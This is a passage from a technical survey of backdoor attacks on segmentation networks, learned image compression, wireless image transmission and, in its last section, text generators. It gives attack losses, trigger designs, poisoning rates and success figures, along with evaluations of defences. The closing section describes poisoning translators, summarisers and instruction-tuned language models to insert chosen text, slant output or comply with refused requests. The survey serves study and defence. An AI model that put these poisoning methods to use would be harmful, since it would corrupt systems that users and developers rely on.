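Suppose the trigger's opacity can be 0.4 or 0.6, and the sums Gᵢ + log ξᵢ for these options are 1.0 and 0.5. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the mixed opacity is about 0.48. At τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so it is almost exactly 0.4. The attacker starts with a high τ, adjusts the probabilities to reduce the surrogate's error on the false labels, and lowers τ until one option for each setting has nearly all the weight.

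For an attack on cars, the lists allow 4 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 2,520 combinations, but most of the choices mattered little. In attacks that relabelled cars as road, the four shapes gave an ASR between 91.9% and 94.6%, and a logo did slightly better than the circle the search had selected. Position mattered more, with an ASR of 94.3% when the trigger was at the centre of the car, 88.9% at a random point on it and 70.1% outside it. The number of copies mattered when the victim was a large surface, where one trigger gave an ASR of 48.6% and five gave 93.2%.

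BADSEG also includes a rule for choosing which class to turn into which. The attacker averages the surrogate's internal features over all the pixels of each class and measures the distances between these averages. Classes that are close together should be easier to swap. Car and road were the second-closest pair, but the results give little support to using this rule to choose a target, since cars became sky 92.5% of the time and road 94.3%. The choice of victim had a far larger effect. With road as the target, the ASR was 75.0% for people, 40.5% for riders and 1.4% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for trains to how rarely they appear in the data. BADSEG's headline figure of 94.3% for making objects vanish is for cars, the easiest of the eight victims tested.

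The attacks also worked on three transformer networks, with ASRs from 88.7% to 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a small version of SAM 2, a successor to the Segment Anything Model (SAM). A user of SAM clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there without naming its class. With no labels to swap, the backdoor had to distort the outline, erase it or add a false one. On photographs of chemistry laboratories, the ASRs were 91.3%, 90.8% and 91.7%. However, they define ASR by pixels that receive the wrong class, and this definition doesn't apply to a model without classes. They also don't say how distorted an outline has to be for the attack to count as a success.

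### Stronger attacks or different tests?

Zhang and colleagues base part of their claim that earlier work underestimated the threat on the goals researchers had tried, but they understate what came before. Li and colleagues' table of classes can express any swap. With their basic attack and a poisoning rate of 15%, Lan and colleagues relabelled buses as trucks with an ASR of 74.6%, buildings as sky with 91.7%, and sidewalk as road with 93.5%. They also attacked a transformer, SegFormer, which was easier to backdoor than DeepLabV3. The object-free attack already affected only the object that carried the trigger. In 2025, *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* introduced a way to target selected objects in networks that combine ordinary and thermal images. The clearest additions by Zhang and colleagues are hallucinated objects,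 conditional triggers and the attacks on SAM.

The other part of the claim is that BADSEG's triggers are more effective. Zhang and colleagues re-ran three earlier attacks with ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K. They reported an ASR of 18.2% for the Li attack, 78.6% for the object-free attack and 83.1% for the Influencer attack, compared with 94.3% for BADSEG's car-to-road attack.

The 18.2% is probably not a fair measure of the Li attack. Li and colleagues reported 77.9% to 83.2% with the black line, though with other data and classes. Lan and colleagues got 35.4% with it on Cityscapes with 5% of the images poisoned. The trigger in the re-run may also have been different. Zhang and colleagues give a PSNR of 10.7 dB between clean images and images with the line, which means a mean squared error of about 0.085. Even if every pixel it covered had been white, a black line eight pixels wide could cause an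 error that large only in an image less than about 95 pixels high.

The comparison with the Influencer attack is closer, but the Influencer trigger never touches the car, while BADSEG's is at the car's centre. When Zhang and colleagues placed BADSEG's trigger outside the car, its ASR was 70.1%, 13 points below the Influencer attack's. BADSEG's trigger was smaller and partly transparent, so the result doesn't prove that its design is worse, but position could account for BADSEG's whole lead.

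Zhang and colleagues also write that earlier attacks typically needed to poison 10% to 20% of the data, whereas theirs works at 5%. Lan and colleagues had already reported an ASR of 92.5% with 5% of the data poisoned and scrambled labels. BADSEG's car-to-road attack has an ASR of 87.9% at the same poisoning rate, but its main results are for a rate of 20%.

The better-supported improvement is that the trigger is harder to see. The PSNR between clean and triggered images was 40.4 dB for BADSEG's car-to-road attack and 24.5 dB for the Influencer attack. A faint trigger is useful to an attacker whose data somebody might inspect, but it may be less useful on the road, where it has to survive printing, distance and poor light. Zhang and colleagues discuss stickers on parked cars but report no physical test.

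### Defences on segmentation networks

Defenders have mostly borrowed methods from image classification. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them against nine attacks. Three of the six try to remove the backdoor. Two of these are the steps of fine-pruning, which the team tested separately. One step fine-tunes the network on clean images, and the other prunes the last layer's least active channels. The third method, anti-backdoor learning, uses training loss to look for poisoned examples and retrains the network without relying on them.

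The other three try to recognise triggered images. STRIP checks whether predictions stay unusually stable when the defender disturbs the image. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, and checks whether the predictions fail at inconsistent levels of severity. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among the network's internal features. For these three, the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect separation of clean and triggered images and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

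| Defence | Measure | Influencer attack | BADSEG, car to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ASR | 83.1% | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | ASR | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| Pruning 10% of channels | ASR | 82.0% | 93.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | ASR | 71.8% | 77.5% |
| STRIP | AUC | 0.459 | 0.502 |
| TeCo, most sensitive setting | AUC | 0.577 | 0.610 |
| Beatrix, largest class in the image | AUC | 0.515 | 0.505 |

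Fine-tuning was the only method that greatly reduced the ASR, and its effect varies between studies. With the same share of clean data, it reduced the ASR of Lan and colleagues' basic attack from 93.0% to 7.7%, but that of the nearest-position version only to 55.1%. Abbasi and colleagues report that ConSeg kept an ASR above 80% after fine-tuning on 20% clean data. Pruning fails more consistently. When Lan and colleagues deleted 30 of 256 channels, the ASR stayed above 84%, while clean mIoU fell from about 73% to between 58% and 61%.

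The detectors may fail partly because of how Zhang and colleagues adapted them. STRIP needs one score per image, so they combined the entropy of all the pixels. If the victim covers 5% of the image, even a large change in its entropy has little effect on the average for the whole image. A detector that scored each region or class separately might do better, so the tests are stronger evidence against the simple adaptations than against the underlying ideas.

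Frequency analysis can still detect an obvious trigger. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of clean and triggered images. Its average AUC was 0.97 for the Influencer trigger but only 0.55 for ConSeg, whose trigger, a pasted motorcycle, has the frequencies of an ordinary photograph.

Some defences take the structure of segmentation into account. Mao and colleagues proposed one, Segment Cleanse, along with their object-free attack. According to *RePAIR* (2026), Segment Cleanse adapts Neural Cleanse to reconstruct possible triggers at the level of objects, then retrains the network to remove the backdoors it finds. The defender needs clean data and must be able to modify the model, so someone who can only send images to the network cannot use it. In October 2026, *RePAIR*, which itself works on reconstructing backdoors in segmentation networks,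 still described research on such defences as limited.

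## Learned image compression and transmission, 2020 to 2026

A backdoor in an image-compression network can make it return the wrong picture or produce a file many times too large. The first backdoor attacks on networks that output images came in 2020 and targeted autoencoders, the design used in learned image compression.

### Autoencoders that return the wrong picture

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the output as close as possible to the input.

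*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker control of this training. For ordinary batches, the attacker penalises the difference between output and input, as an honest developer would. For the other batches, he stamps a coloured square near the corner of every image and penalises the difference between the output and a target picture. The target can be one fixed picture for all triggered images or the negative of each input image.

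The researchers measured the attack by the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target rather than by an attack success rate (ASR). They called this MSE the backdoor error. It was almost zero on all three datasets when the target was a fixed picture. The table gives the other results.

| Dataset | Rise in clean MSE, fixed target | Rise in clean MSE, negative as target | Backdoor error, negative as target |
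|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0107 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |

A negative is a harder target than a fixed picture because the network has to preserve the image's content while inverting it, rather than just memorise one output. Even so, the backdoored face model produced negatives almost as accurately as it reproduced clean faces, for which its MSE was 0.0031. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the PSNR was 24.4 dB for the negatives and 25.1 dB for the clean faces. The negatives of CIFAR-10 images were less accurate, with a typical error of a tenth of the full range.

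These conditions favored the attacker. Every training image appeared both with and without the trigger, so half the data carried it. The trigger was an easily visible square, 20 pixels wide in the 128 × 128 face images.

Salem and colleagues also attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a new image. One network, the generator, makes the images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. There is no input image to stamp with a trigger, so the attacker sets the last random number to −100 instead. The attacker trains the generator against two discriminators, one trained on the whole dataset and the other on only the images the attacker wants. With the trigger, the generator produces only the digits 0 to 4, for example, or only women's faces.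 Without it, the images scored within about 2% of a clean GAN's on a standard measure of quality. A number drawn from the usual bell curve will practically never be −100, so users won't trigger the backdoor by chance, but a simple check on the range of the inputs would block it.

In *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?*, Taneja, Chen and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training of networks that reconstruct images, where a wrong output could lead to a misdiagnosis. Basic attacks that embedded a trigger by rule of thumb performed poorly, although similar attacks work well on classifiers. The researchers got significantly better results from bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In poisoning attacks of this type, the inner problem is to train the network on the poisoned data, and the outer problem is to adjust the poison so that the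 trained network misbehaves. Kurita and colleagues faced a problem with the same structure when they designed a text backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Later attacks on compression also optimise the trigger together with the network.

### How a learned codec works

A codec is a program that compresses an image into a file and later restores it. Engineers designed JPEG's rules by hand, while a learned codec gets its rules through training.

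The encoder turns the image x into a latent code y, as in an autoencoder. The quantiser rounds each number in y to a whole number, giving ŷ, which discards some detail. The entropy model estimates the probability of each rounded value, and an arithmetic coder uses these probabilities to write ŷ as a string of bits. A value with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a value with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a value with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. The decoder then turns ŷ into the restored image x̂.

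Developers train all four parts together to minimise

L(x) = R(x) + λ·D(x)

The rate R(x) is the estimated number of bits, and the distortion D(x) is the squared error between x and x̂. The weight λ sets how much distortion counts relative to rate. A codec trained with a large λ uses more bits to keep the picture accurate, so developers train a separate model for each quality level. Rounding has no useful gradient because a small change in y usually leaves ŷ the same, so during training the quantiser adds random noise between −½ and ½ instead of rounding.

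An attacker can target either term of a learned image compression model's loss, raising the bit rate so that the file is too large or raising the distortion so that the decoded picture is wrong, whereas an attack on a classifier can only make it give wrong answers.

### A backdoor in the encoder

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023), Yu, Wang and colleagues say they were the first to plant a backdoor in a learned codec. They modified the model because ordinary data poisoning hardly works when each training image is also its own target output.

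The attacker has a trained codec but not its private training data. He fine-tunes the encoder on public images, mainly 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, and leaves the entropy model and decoder unchanged. This makes the attack more practical because people who open compressed images usually have only the decoder, which he doesn't need to replace. Whoever compresses the images must download his encoder, and he must add the trigger to an image before it is encoded, for example by uploading an image with the trigger to a service that stores photographs in compressed form.

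A separate small network, T, adds the trigger. It divides the image into blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each one, adds a pattern to the result and converts the blocks back into pixels. The pattern is the product of one part that selects 16 of 64 middle frequencies and another that sets the pattern's strength in each block based on the image. Because T works block by block, the attacker can use images of any size.

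The attacker trains T and the encoder together by minimising

L_attack + γ·max(MSE(x, x_p), ε²)

where x_p = T(x) is the triggered image, ε is 0.005 and γ is 10,000. The second term keeps the trigger faint. It stays at 0.25 as long as the MSE between the clean and triggered images is at most 0.000025, and it doubles if the MSE doubles beyond that. The trigger therefore gains nothing by becoming fainter than this limit, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 46 dB.

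The first part, L_attack, depends on what the attacker wants. To inflate the file, he minimises

R(x) + λ·max(D(x), D(x_p)) − β·R(x_p)

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the files for triggered images grow, while the other terms keep clean files small and both pictures accurate. The entropy model is fixed, so the encoder can make a file larger only by producing values to which the model assigns low probability, which take many bits to encode.

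To ruin the picture, he minimises

max(R(x), R(x_p)) + λ·D(x) + βλ·P(x, f(x_p))

where f is the whole codec and P is the PSNR between the original image and the output for its triggered version. A low P means a badly damaged picture. The first term keeps the triggered file at about the normal size, so that its length does not give the attack away.

The max in each formula spared Yu and colleagues from choosing a weight by hand. If they had added the two distortions instead, a poorly chosen weight could have let one of them dominate the training. With the max, only the larger distortion counts. If the distortion is 10 for the clean image and 14 for the triggered one, training reduces the triggered image's distortion until it falls below 10, and then turns to the clean image. In a test of the file-size attack, using the max raised the size of triggered images from 8.52 to 9.45 bits per pixel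 (bpp). Adjusting the trigger's strength from block to block made less difference, since the attack still reached 9.08 bpp without it.

### One codec with four triggers

An attacker can put several backdoors in the same encoder. Yu and colleagues trained four trigger networks, each with its own goal, on Cheng-Anchor, a codec from 2020. In each training step, they updated the encoder on the sum of the four attack losses, then updated each trigger network on its own loss. Two of the triggers attack compression, and the other two mislead a segmentation network that receives the decompressed image.

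Tests of the compression attacks used the Kodak set, 24 photographs commonly used to compare codecs. Each photograph is 768 × 512 pixels, so a clean image compressed to 0.2600 bits per pixel (bpp) takes about 12.8 kB. With the file-size trigger, the rate rises to 9.053 bpp and the image takes about 445 kB.

| Input and codec | PSNR (dB) | bpp | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, original codec | 31.08 | 0.2749 | 13.5 kB |
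| Clean image, backdoored codec | 30.85 | 0.2600 | 12.8 kB |
| File-size trigger, backdoored codec | 31.09 | 9.053 | 445 kB |
| Quality trigger, backdoored codec | 5.02 | 0.2240 | 11.0 kB |

On clean images, the backdoored codec loses 0.23 dB but also makes files 5% smaller, so a user comparing it with the original codec might think it just used a slightly different trade-off between quality and file size. The file-size trigger makes the file 35 times as large, and almost none of the extra data improves the picture. A company that stored or transmitted many such images would pay for the additional space and couldn't tell why from the pictures alone.

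The quality trigger destroys the picture, leaving a PSNR of 5.02 dB. That means an MSE of about 0.31, or a typical error of more than half the range from black to white. A plain mid-grey rectangle would score at least 6 dB, because no pixel can differ from mid-grey by more than half the range. The damage is in the stored file, so someone who deleted the original after compressing it could not recover the picture with the normal decoder.

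The four backdoors interfere little with one another. A codec with only the file-size backdoor reached 9.45 bpp, compared with 9.05 in the shared model.

### Errors in a model nobody touched

The other two triggers leave the decompressed image looking normal but change a downstream model's output. Suppose a car's camera compresses its images and sends them to a computer that segments them. The attacker modifies only the codec, but the segmentation network labels the cars in the images as road.

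To train this attack, he runs the codec's output through a segmentation network d and minimises

L(x) + α·L(x_p) + β·CE(m, d(f(x_p)))

The first two terms are the usual codec loss for the clean and triggered images. In the third, CE measures how far the network's predictions are from m, a false label map in which car pixels are labeled "road" and all other pixels keep their labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to the pixels that show a car, so he needs to know where the cars are in each image. He also needs access to the camera's output, which Lan and colleagues did not need for the printed Hello Kitty they put beside the road.

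In the model with four triggers, one trigger made the segmentation network label 78.2% of car pixels as road, and another made it label 95.3% of vegetation pixels as building. These percentages are calculated slightly differently from the ASRs for segmentation networks. They count only pixels that the network gives the original label, such as car, in the clean image after compression, so they exclude cars that it misses even without a trigger.

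With a codec trained only for the car-to-road attack, the mean ASR over six quality levels was 71.5%. The test used a segmentation network with a different backbone (the part that extracts features) from the one in training, so the attack does not depend on one exact downstream model. The ASR was generally lower at high quality levels, falling from 82.0% at level 3 to 58.4% at level 6. This may be because a higher λ in the formula penalizes image errors more heavily, while the reward for fooling the segmentation network stays the same. The MSE between the clean and triggered outputs averaged 0.000072, a PSNR of about 41 dB, so a person comparing them would be unlikely to see a difference.

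Yu and colleagues also proposed a beneficial use of the same method. A user adds a trigger to a photograph of a face, and the codec removes identifying features while keeping the face natural-looking. They trained the trigger to reduce the similarity that a face recognition network measures between the clean and triggered outputs. On 100 pairs of photographs, recognition accuracy was over 90% without the trigger. With the trigger, it was 3% at the lowest quality level but 56% at the highest, so protection would be weak for anyone who wanted a sharp photograph. The protection would also work only if everyone who compressed the photograph used the modified encoder.

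### How much the frequency trigger adds

For comparison, Yu and colleagues adapted *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), an attack on image classifiers. LIRA also learns its trigger and the backdoored model together, but its trigger network changes pixels directly instead of DCT frequencies. Both attacks used the same losses and limit on visibility, so the comparison mostly tests the trigger's design.

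The frequency trigger did better overall, though its advantage varied greatly. In the car-to-road attack, LIRA's mean ASR was 56.9%, nearly 15 points below the frequency trigger's. Most of this gap comes from the lowest quality level, where LIRA reached 6.0% and the frequency trigger 76.4%. Over the other five levels, LIRA averaged 67.0% and the frequency trigger 70.6%. LIRA also failed to ruin pictures at low quality settings. At those settings, a codec discards most fine detail, so a pixel-based trigger may lose too much of its signal before the encoder can respond to it.

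Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, extended the comparison to more attacks and to five codecs, including ones built on transformers and diffusion models. In these tests, the BadNets trigger is a white square, the Blended trigger is a faint Hello Kitty image, and the FTrojan trigger is added at fixed DCT frequencies. FTrojan had little success with its original two frequencies, so the team used 100. The table gives the mean over all quality levels for three of the codecs. A stronger attack gives higher values in the file-size columns and lower values in the quality columns.

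| Attack | File size, AE-Hyperprior (bpp) | File size, STF (bpp) | File size, CDC (bpp) | Quality, AE-Hyperprior (dB) | Quality, STF (dB) | Quality, CDC (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.74 | 0.79 | 20.75 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 15.7 |
| BadNets | 1.19 | 25.82 | 21.07 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 5.5 |
| FTrojan | 5.60 | 42.62 | 29.64 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| LIRA | 5.91 | 43.72 | 10.84 | 10.7 | 32.0 | 5.1 |
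| Frequency trigger of 2023 | 6.21 | 43.95 | 30.08 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

On STF, a transformer codec, the attack produced files of 44 bpp, nearly twice the 24 bpp of an uncompressed image. LIRA increased file size almost as much on that codec but did not reduce its picture quality. One of the older methods often came close in any single test, so the frequency trigger's strength is that it works on every codec and goal tested.

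### Surviving JPEG and unfamiliar networks

Light processing before compression, such as blur, noise or JPEG, often weakened the 2023 trigger, though reducing the number of colours had less effect. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues changed both the trigger and the encoder to withstand such processing.

To choose frequencies that better survive image processing, they add a trial trigger at all the middle frequencies, blur the image, add noise to it or compress it as JPEG, and measure how much each frequency changes. They multiply the results of the three tests into one sensitivity score and keep the 16 least sensitive frequencies. They then adjust the trigger's strength at each frequency according to its reliability, multiplying it by 1.22 for the most reliable and 0.71 for the least. In a second training stage, the encoder learns from triggered images that have already gone through the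 processing.

On AE-Hyperprior, the new file-size attack was slightly weaker than the older one without any processing, reaching 6.07 bpp compared with 6.21. After strong random noise, the new attack still reached 6.32 bpp, while the older one fell to 4.07. JPEG compression at quality 50 removed more than half of even the new attack's effect, reducing it to 2.53 bpp, and it reduced the older attack to 0.80, barely above the 0.74 of the largely ineffective Blended trigger.

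A more visible trigger can survive JPEG compression better. In an attack meant to ruin the output of CDC, the diffusion codec, the older frequency trigger left the picture at 28.4 dB after JPEG at quality 50. The improved one lowered it to 17.7 dB, and the plain BadNets square to 9.0 dB. The square changes the image far more, giving a PSNR of about 23 dB against 46 dB for the frequency trigger, and JPEG preserves large, obvious features.

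The follow-up's other addition is meant to help an attack transfer to downstream models and kinds of image that the attacker did not train on. Yu and colleagues shift the classification boundary in the attack loss. In effect, training has to push a triggered car further past the real boundary than the point where it only just counts as road. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, and the extra distance makes that network more likely to classify the car as road too.

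With this change, the mean ASR of the car-to-road attack rose from 94.6% to 99.0%. Face recognition accuracy on triggered outputs fell from 22.3% to 2.8%, which nearly removes the earlier privacy method's weakness at high quality. The outputs differ slightly more from the clean ones, with the typical error in street scenes rising from 0.0083 to 0.0104.

These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. In the text, the street test uses a different segmentation network from the one used in training, but the results table lists the training network. If the test did use the training network, that would explain why even the unmodified attack scores 94.6% here after averaging 71.5% in 2023. The face test also uses the same type of recognition network as the training. Both results show that the new loss makes the attack stronger, but a proper test of transfer requires a network the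 attacker has never used.

### A radio channel as the trigger

Some proposed wireless systems combine compression and transmission in one network. A conventional system compresses an image into bits, adds error-correcting codes and transmits the result. In joint source-channel coding, the encoder turns the image directly into the signal values z that the antenna sends. The radio channel changes them into

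ẑ = Hz + n

where H is the channel gain, which describes how the signal strengthens, weakens or shifts on its way, and n is random noise. The decoder reconstructs the image from ẑ. Developers train the encoder and decoder together with a simulated channel between them.

Earlier backdoors in these systems put the trigger in the image. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes BASS, which adds a pattern to the image, and CSBA, which uses the image's natural content, such as a road sign. Wan and colleagues instead used the channel as the trigger and did not change the image. One version of their attack responds to a particular statistical distribution of the channel gain H, and the other to a particular noise power. The attacker controls the training and delivers a finished model. When the signal passes through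 the chosen kind of channel, the receiver reconstructs the attacker's image instead of the sender's.

The decoder does not receive the noise power as an input, but it can learn to infer it from the average power of the received values. Suppose the transmitter always sends at an average power of 1 and the gain is also 1. The received values then have an average power of about 1.1 when the noise power is 0.1, and about 2 when the noise power is 1. The average over the many values that make up an image is stable enough to distinguish these cases.

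A defence that inspects or cleans input images would find nothing, because the images contain no trigger. The attacker does not have to be present, since bad weather or a moving obstacle might produce the channel conditions that activate the backdoor. Wan and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one if the attacker only wants to disrupt communication, but it also gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. Users expect blurred or noisy pictures when reception is poor, so a sharp picture of something else would be hard to attribute to the channel.

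Wan and colleagues report an attack success rate close to 100% in simulations with several network designs and three datasets. They give the example of a medical scan that arrives with its tumour hidden. The decoder would have to hide the tumour in each patient's scan and keep the rest intact, which is much harder than returning a picture chosen in advance. A real radio link would also be a harder test than a simulation, because its gain and noise vary together and seldom match a single distribution.

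### What codecs do to a classifier's triggers

Codecs also affect backdoors aimed at other models. Most studies of image classifiers add a faint trigger to the training images and feed them straight to the network. In practice, people store and send datasets as compressed files, and compression discards the fine detail where many faint triggers are hidden.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured how much compression reduces the attack success rate (ASR). They passed both clean and poisoned images through the same learned codec before training a classifier on them. They tested three invisible triggers: FTrojan, which changes DCT frequencies; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for two classifiers, in percent. The columns headed "restored" show the effect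 of a countermeasure they designed for the attacker.

| Trigger | ResNet18, compressed | ResNet18, restored | MobileNetV2, compressed | MobileNetV2, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5 | 94.9 | 10.7 | 91.6 |
| WaNet | 77.6 | 98.4 | 16.7 | 96.4 |
| BppAttack | 44.2 | 96.2 | 13.1 | 94.7 |

All three triggers have a high ASR on uncompressed images. Li and colleagues consider WaNet more robust than the others because bending an image depends less on fine detail, but its ASR was 16.7% with MobileNetV2, so this advantage does not hold for every classifier. Compression also defeated two clean-label attacks, whose ASRs on traffic signs were 10.0% and 17.3%.

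Even triggers made of compression artefacts failed. Two earlier attacks had marked poisoned images by compressing them, while leaving clean images uncompressed. When every image goes through the codec, clean images carry artefacts too, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 23.2% for one attack and 27.1% for the other.

The countermeasure uses region-of-interest coding, a common feature of codecs. Whoever compresses an image supplies a mask that assigns more bits to some areas than to others, and an ordinary decoder can open the file. Li and colleagues compute the mask from the high-frequency detail of the poisoned image, so the codec assigns more bits to the areas containing the trigger. They also compress clean images with masks computed from poisoned images, because otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise the mask's effects instead of the trigger.

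An ablation suggests that this precaution only partly worked. When the researchers removed the original triggers but kept the masks, the ASR was still between 40.8% and 48.0%, compared with less than 1% without either. They nevertheless conclude that the method mainly preserves the original trigger. The method also makes files larger. With one codec, the average traffic-sign image grew by 31%, from 0.789 to 1.036 KiB. The attacker also has to control how the clean images are compressed, so the method suits someone who publishes a whole dataset better than someone who contributes a few images.

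Li and colleagues' second attack uses the mask as the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the picture. The attacker compresses clean images evenly and poisoned images with a checkerboard mask, which leaves slightly different amounts of detail in neighbouring squares. The classifier learns to associate this checkerboard pattern with the target label. The ASR was above 99.5% on CIFAR-10 with each of the five codecs tested, including JPEG 2000, and traffic-sign files grew by about 3%.

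Many websites compress uploaded images again, which also weakens this trigger, and how much depends on the size of its squares. The table gives the ASR on traffic signs after a second compression with JPEG, for a coarse mask of 2 × 2 squares and a fine one of 8 × 8. The last column shows how well a simple detector, trained on the frequencies of images with the same mask, distinguished poisoned images from clean ones. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. All figures are in percent.

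| Mask | ASR, JPEG quality 50 | ASR, JPEG quality 75 | ASR, JPEG quality 90 | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 79.6 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 86.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 73.3 | 88.9 | 96.6 | 71.0 |

The coarse mask survives better but is easier to detect. Detection is less reliable when the defender does not know which mask the attacker used. The detector trained on the fine mask was only 60.5% accurate on the coarse one.

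## Text generators: when the output is open text, 2023 to 2026

Translation, summarisation and chat models generate text one token at a time instead of choosing a label from a list. A backdoor can make such a model insert a sentence chosen by the attacker, praise a particular company, answer requests it should refuse, add faults to program code or output gibberish. The trigger is usually a word or phrase, as in many attacks on text classifiers.

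Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response, which hampers defences that work backwards from an output to its trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses, so Neural Cleanse, for example, could not try every one as a target.

### Scoring open text

With open text, the test of success depends on the attacker's goal.

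| Attacker's goal | Usual test of success |
|---|---|
| A fixed word or sentence | Search the output for it |
| A switch to another language | Identify the language of the output |
| A favourable or hostile slant | A second model rates the output |
| Compliance with harmful requests | A second model decides whether the first one complied |
| Gibberish | Measure the rise in perplexity |

To measure clean performance, researchers compare the output with text written by people. BLEU, used for translation, measures how many runs of one to four words the output shares with that text. ROUGE measures similar overlaps for summaries. Both compare only words, so a summary can score well and still be false or slanted.

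### Putting chosen words into translations

In BadNL, Chen and colleagues made an English-to-German translator add a fixed sentence to its output and counted an attack as successful only if the whole sentence appeared. Three of their trigger types had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% and lowered BLEU by less than 0.2 points. The thesaurus trigger had an ASR of 73%.

Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, used a surname as the trigger. In sentence pairs whose English side contained "him" or "her", they replaced the pronoun with "Brunson" and the matching German word with a derogatory one. A sentence containing a surname still reads naturally, and ONION, which deletes words that do not fit, detected at most 3.9% of the triggers.

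When the researchers trained a translator from scratch with a poisoning rate of 0.02%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90.3% on standard test sentences and 88.3% on real tweets that mentioned the name. BLEU fell by 0.02 points. An already trained translator was harder to backdoor. Its ASR on the standard sentences was 31.3% at the same poisoning rate and 76.5% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues stress that they needed about a tenth of the poisoning rate used against text classifiers, but this mostly reflects their larger dataset. It has 4.5 million sentence pairs, so their rate of 0.02% is 900 pairs, whereas Dai and Chen had backdoored a sentiment classifier with 100 reviews.

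Translation models split rare words into pieces, and a piece can also act as a trigger. After the researchers poisoned 1,000 examples each with "Brunson", "Watson" and "Jackson", twelve other strings ending in "son" also produced the derogatory word. With 3,000 examples of each name, 58 such strings did. However, the strings they list are made-up words such as "rememberson", which a reader would notice.

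Whole sentences were harder to plant than single words. Swapping names in ordinary training sentences rarely made the translator produce the attacker's sentence, so Chen and colleagues added training inputs containing only the trigger name and one random word. The best version succeeded 99.5% of the time when the name came first in the test sentence, but 46.0% when it came at a random position. They also trained the translator to stop writing when it reached the name. On tweets in which the name was the second word, the output stopped at exactly that point 88.2% of the time, but it never did when the name was the first word.

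### A slant instead of a fixed answer

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, designed a backdoor whose output can be both acceptable and biased. Their summariser writes a positive summary of any article that mentions a chosen name. The output can be both only when a task has several acceptable answers. An article has many fair summaries, some more positive than others, whereas a classifier that labels a negative review as positive is wrong.

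The attacker has no ready-made target texts, because he would have to write a different positive summary for each article. He therefore trains the summariser against a second model, a sentiment classifier that acts as a judge. The judge reads words, whereas the summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Choosing one word at each step would interrupt the calculation of gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore give the judge a weighted average of word embeddings, which they call a pseudo-word:

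pseudo-word = Σ p(w) · e(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of word w and e(w) is its embedding. If the summariser gives "escaped" a probability of 0.7 and "fled" 0.3, the judge receives 0.7 of the first embedding plus 0.3 of the second. Small changes in the probabilities then change the judge's rating smoothly, so the attacker can train the summariser to improve it. The full loss is

α·L(x, y) + (1 − α)·J(x\*, z) + (1/c)·[α·L(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·J(x, z̄)]

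L is the ordinary summarising loss and J is the judge's loss. x is the article, y is its reference summary, and x\* and ỹ are the same texts with the trigger name inserted. z is the rating the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and z̄ is the opposite rating. The first two terms train the model on the normal task and the slant. The terms in brackets, which have less weight, keep triggered summaries accurate and stop the slant from spreading to other articles.

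On BBC articles containing the trigger, the judge rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3% for the backdoored model. The ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words, fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Results on other datasets were less consistent. On a large collection of newspaper articles, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points. On patents with the trigger it rose by 8.1 points, but on patents without the trigger it fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, which users could notice.

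These scores come from the same classifier that the attacker trained against, so they partly measure how well the model learned to score highly on that classifier. One backdoored text generator used the word "fantastic" three times in a news item about the killing of a lion. ROUGE did not detect such oddities either. An ordinary summary about an escaped lion scored 47.6, and one that began "A badass lion has escaped" scored 48.5.

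### Poisoned instructions

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by instruction tuning, or training it on many tasks phrased as requests. Some instruction-tuning datasets accept contributions from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who contributes a few dozen to a few hundred examples and has no access to the model. Because instruction tuning teaches a model to handle tasks it has not seen, they expected the poisoning to affect those tasks too.

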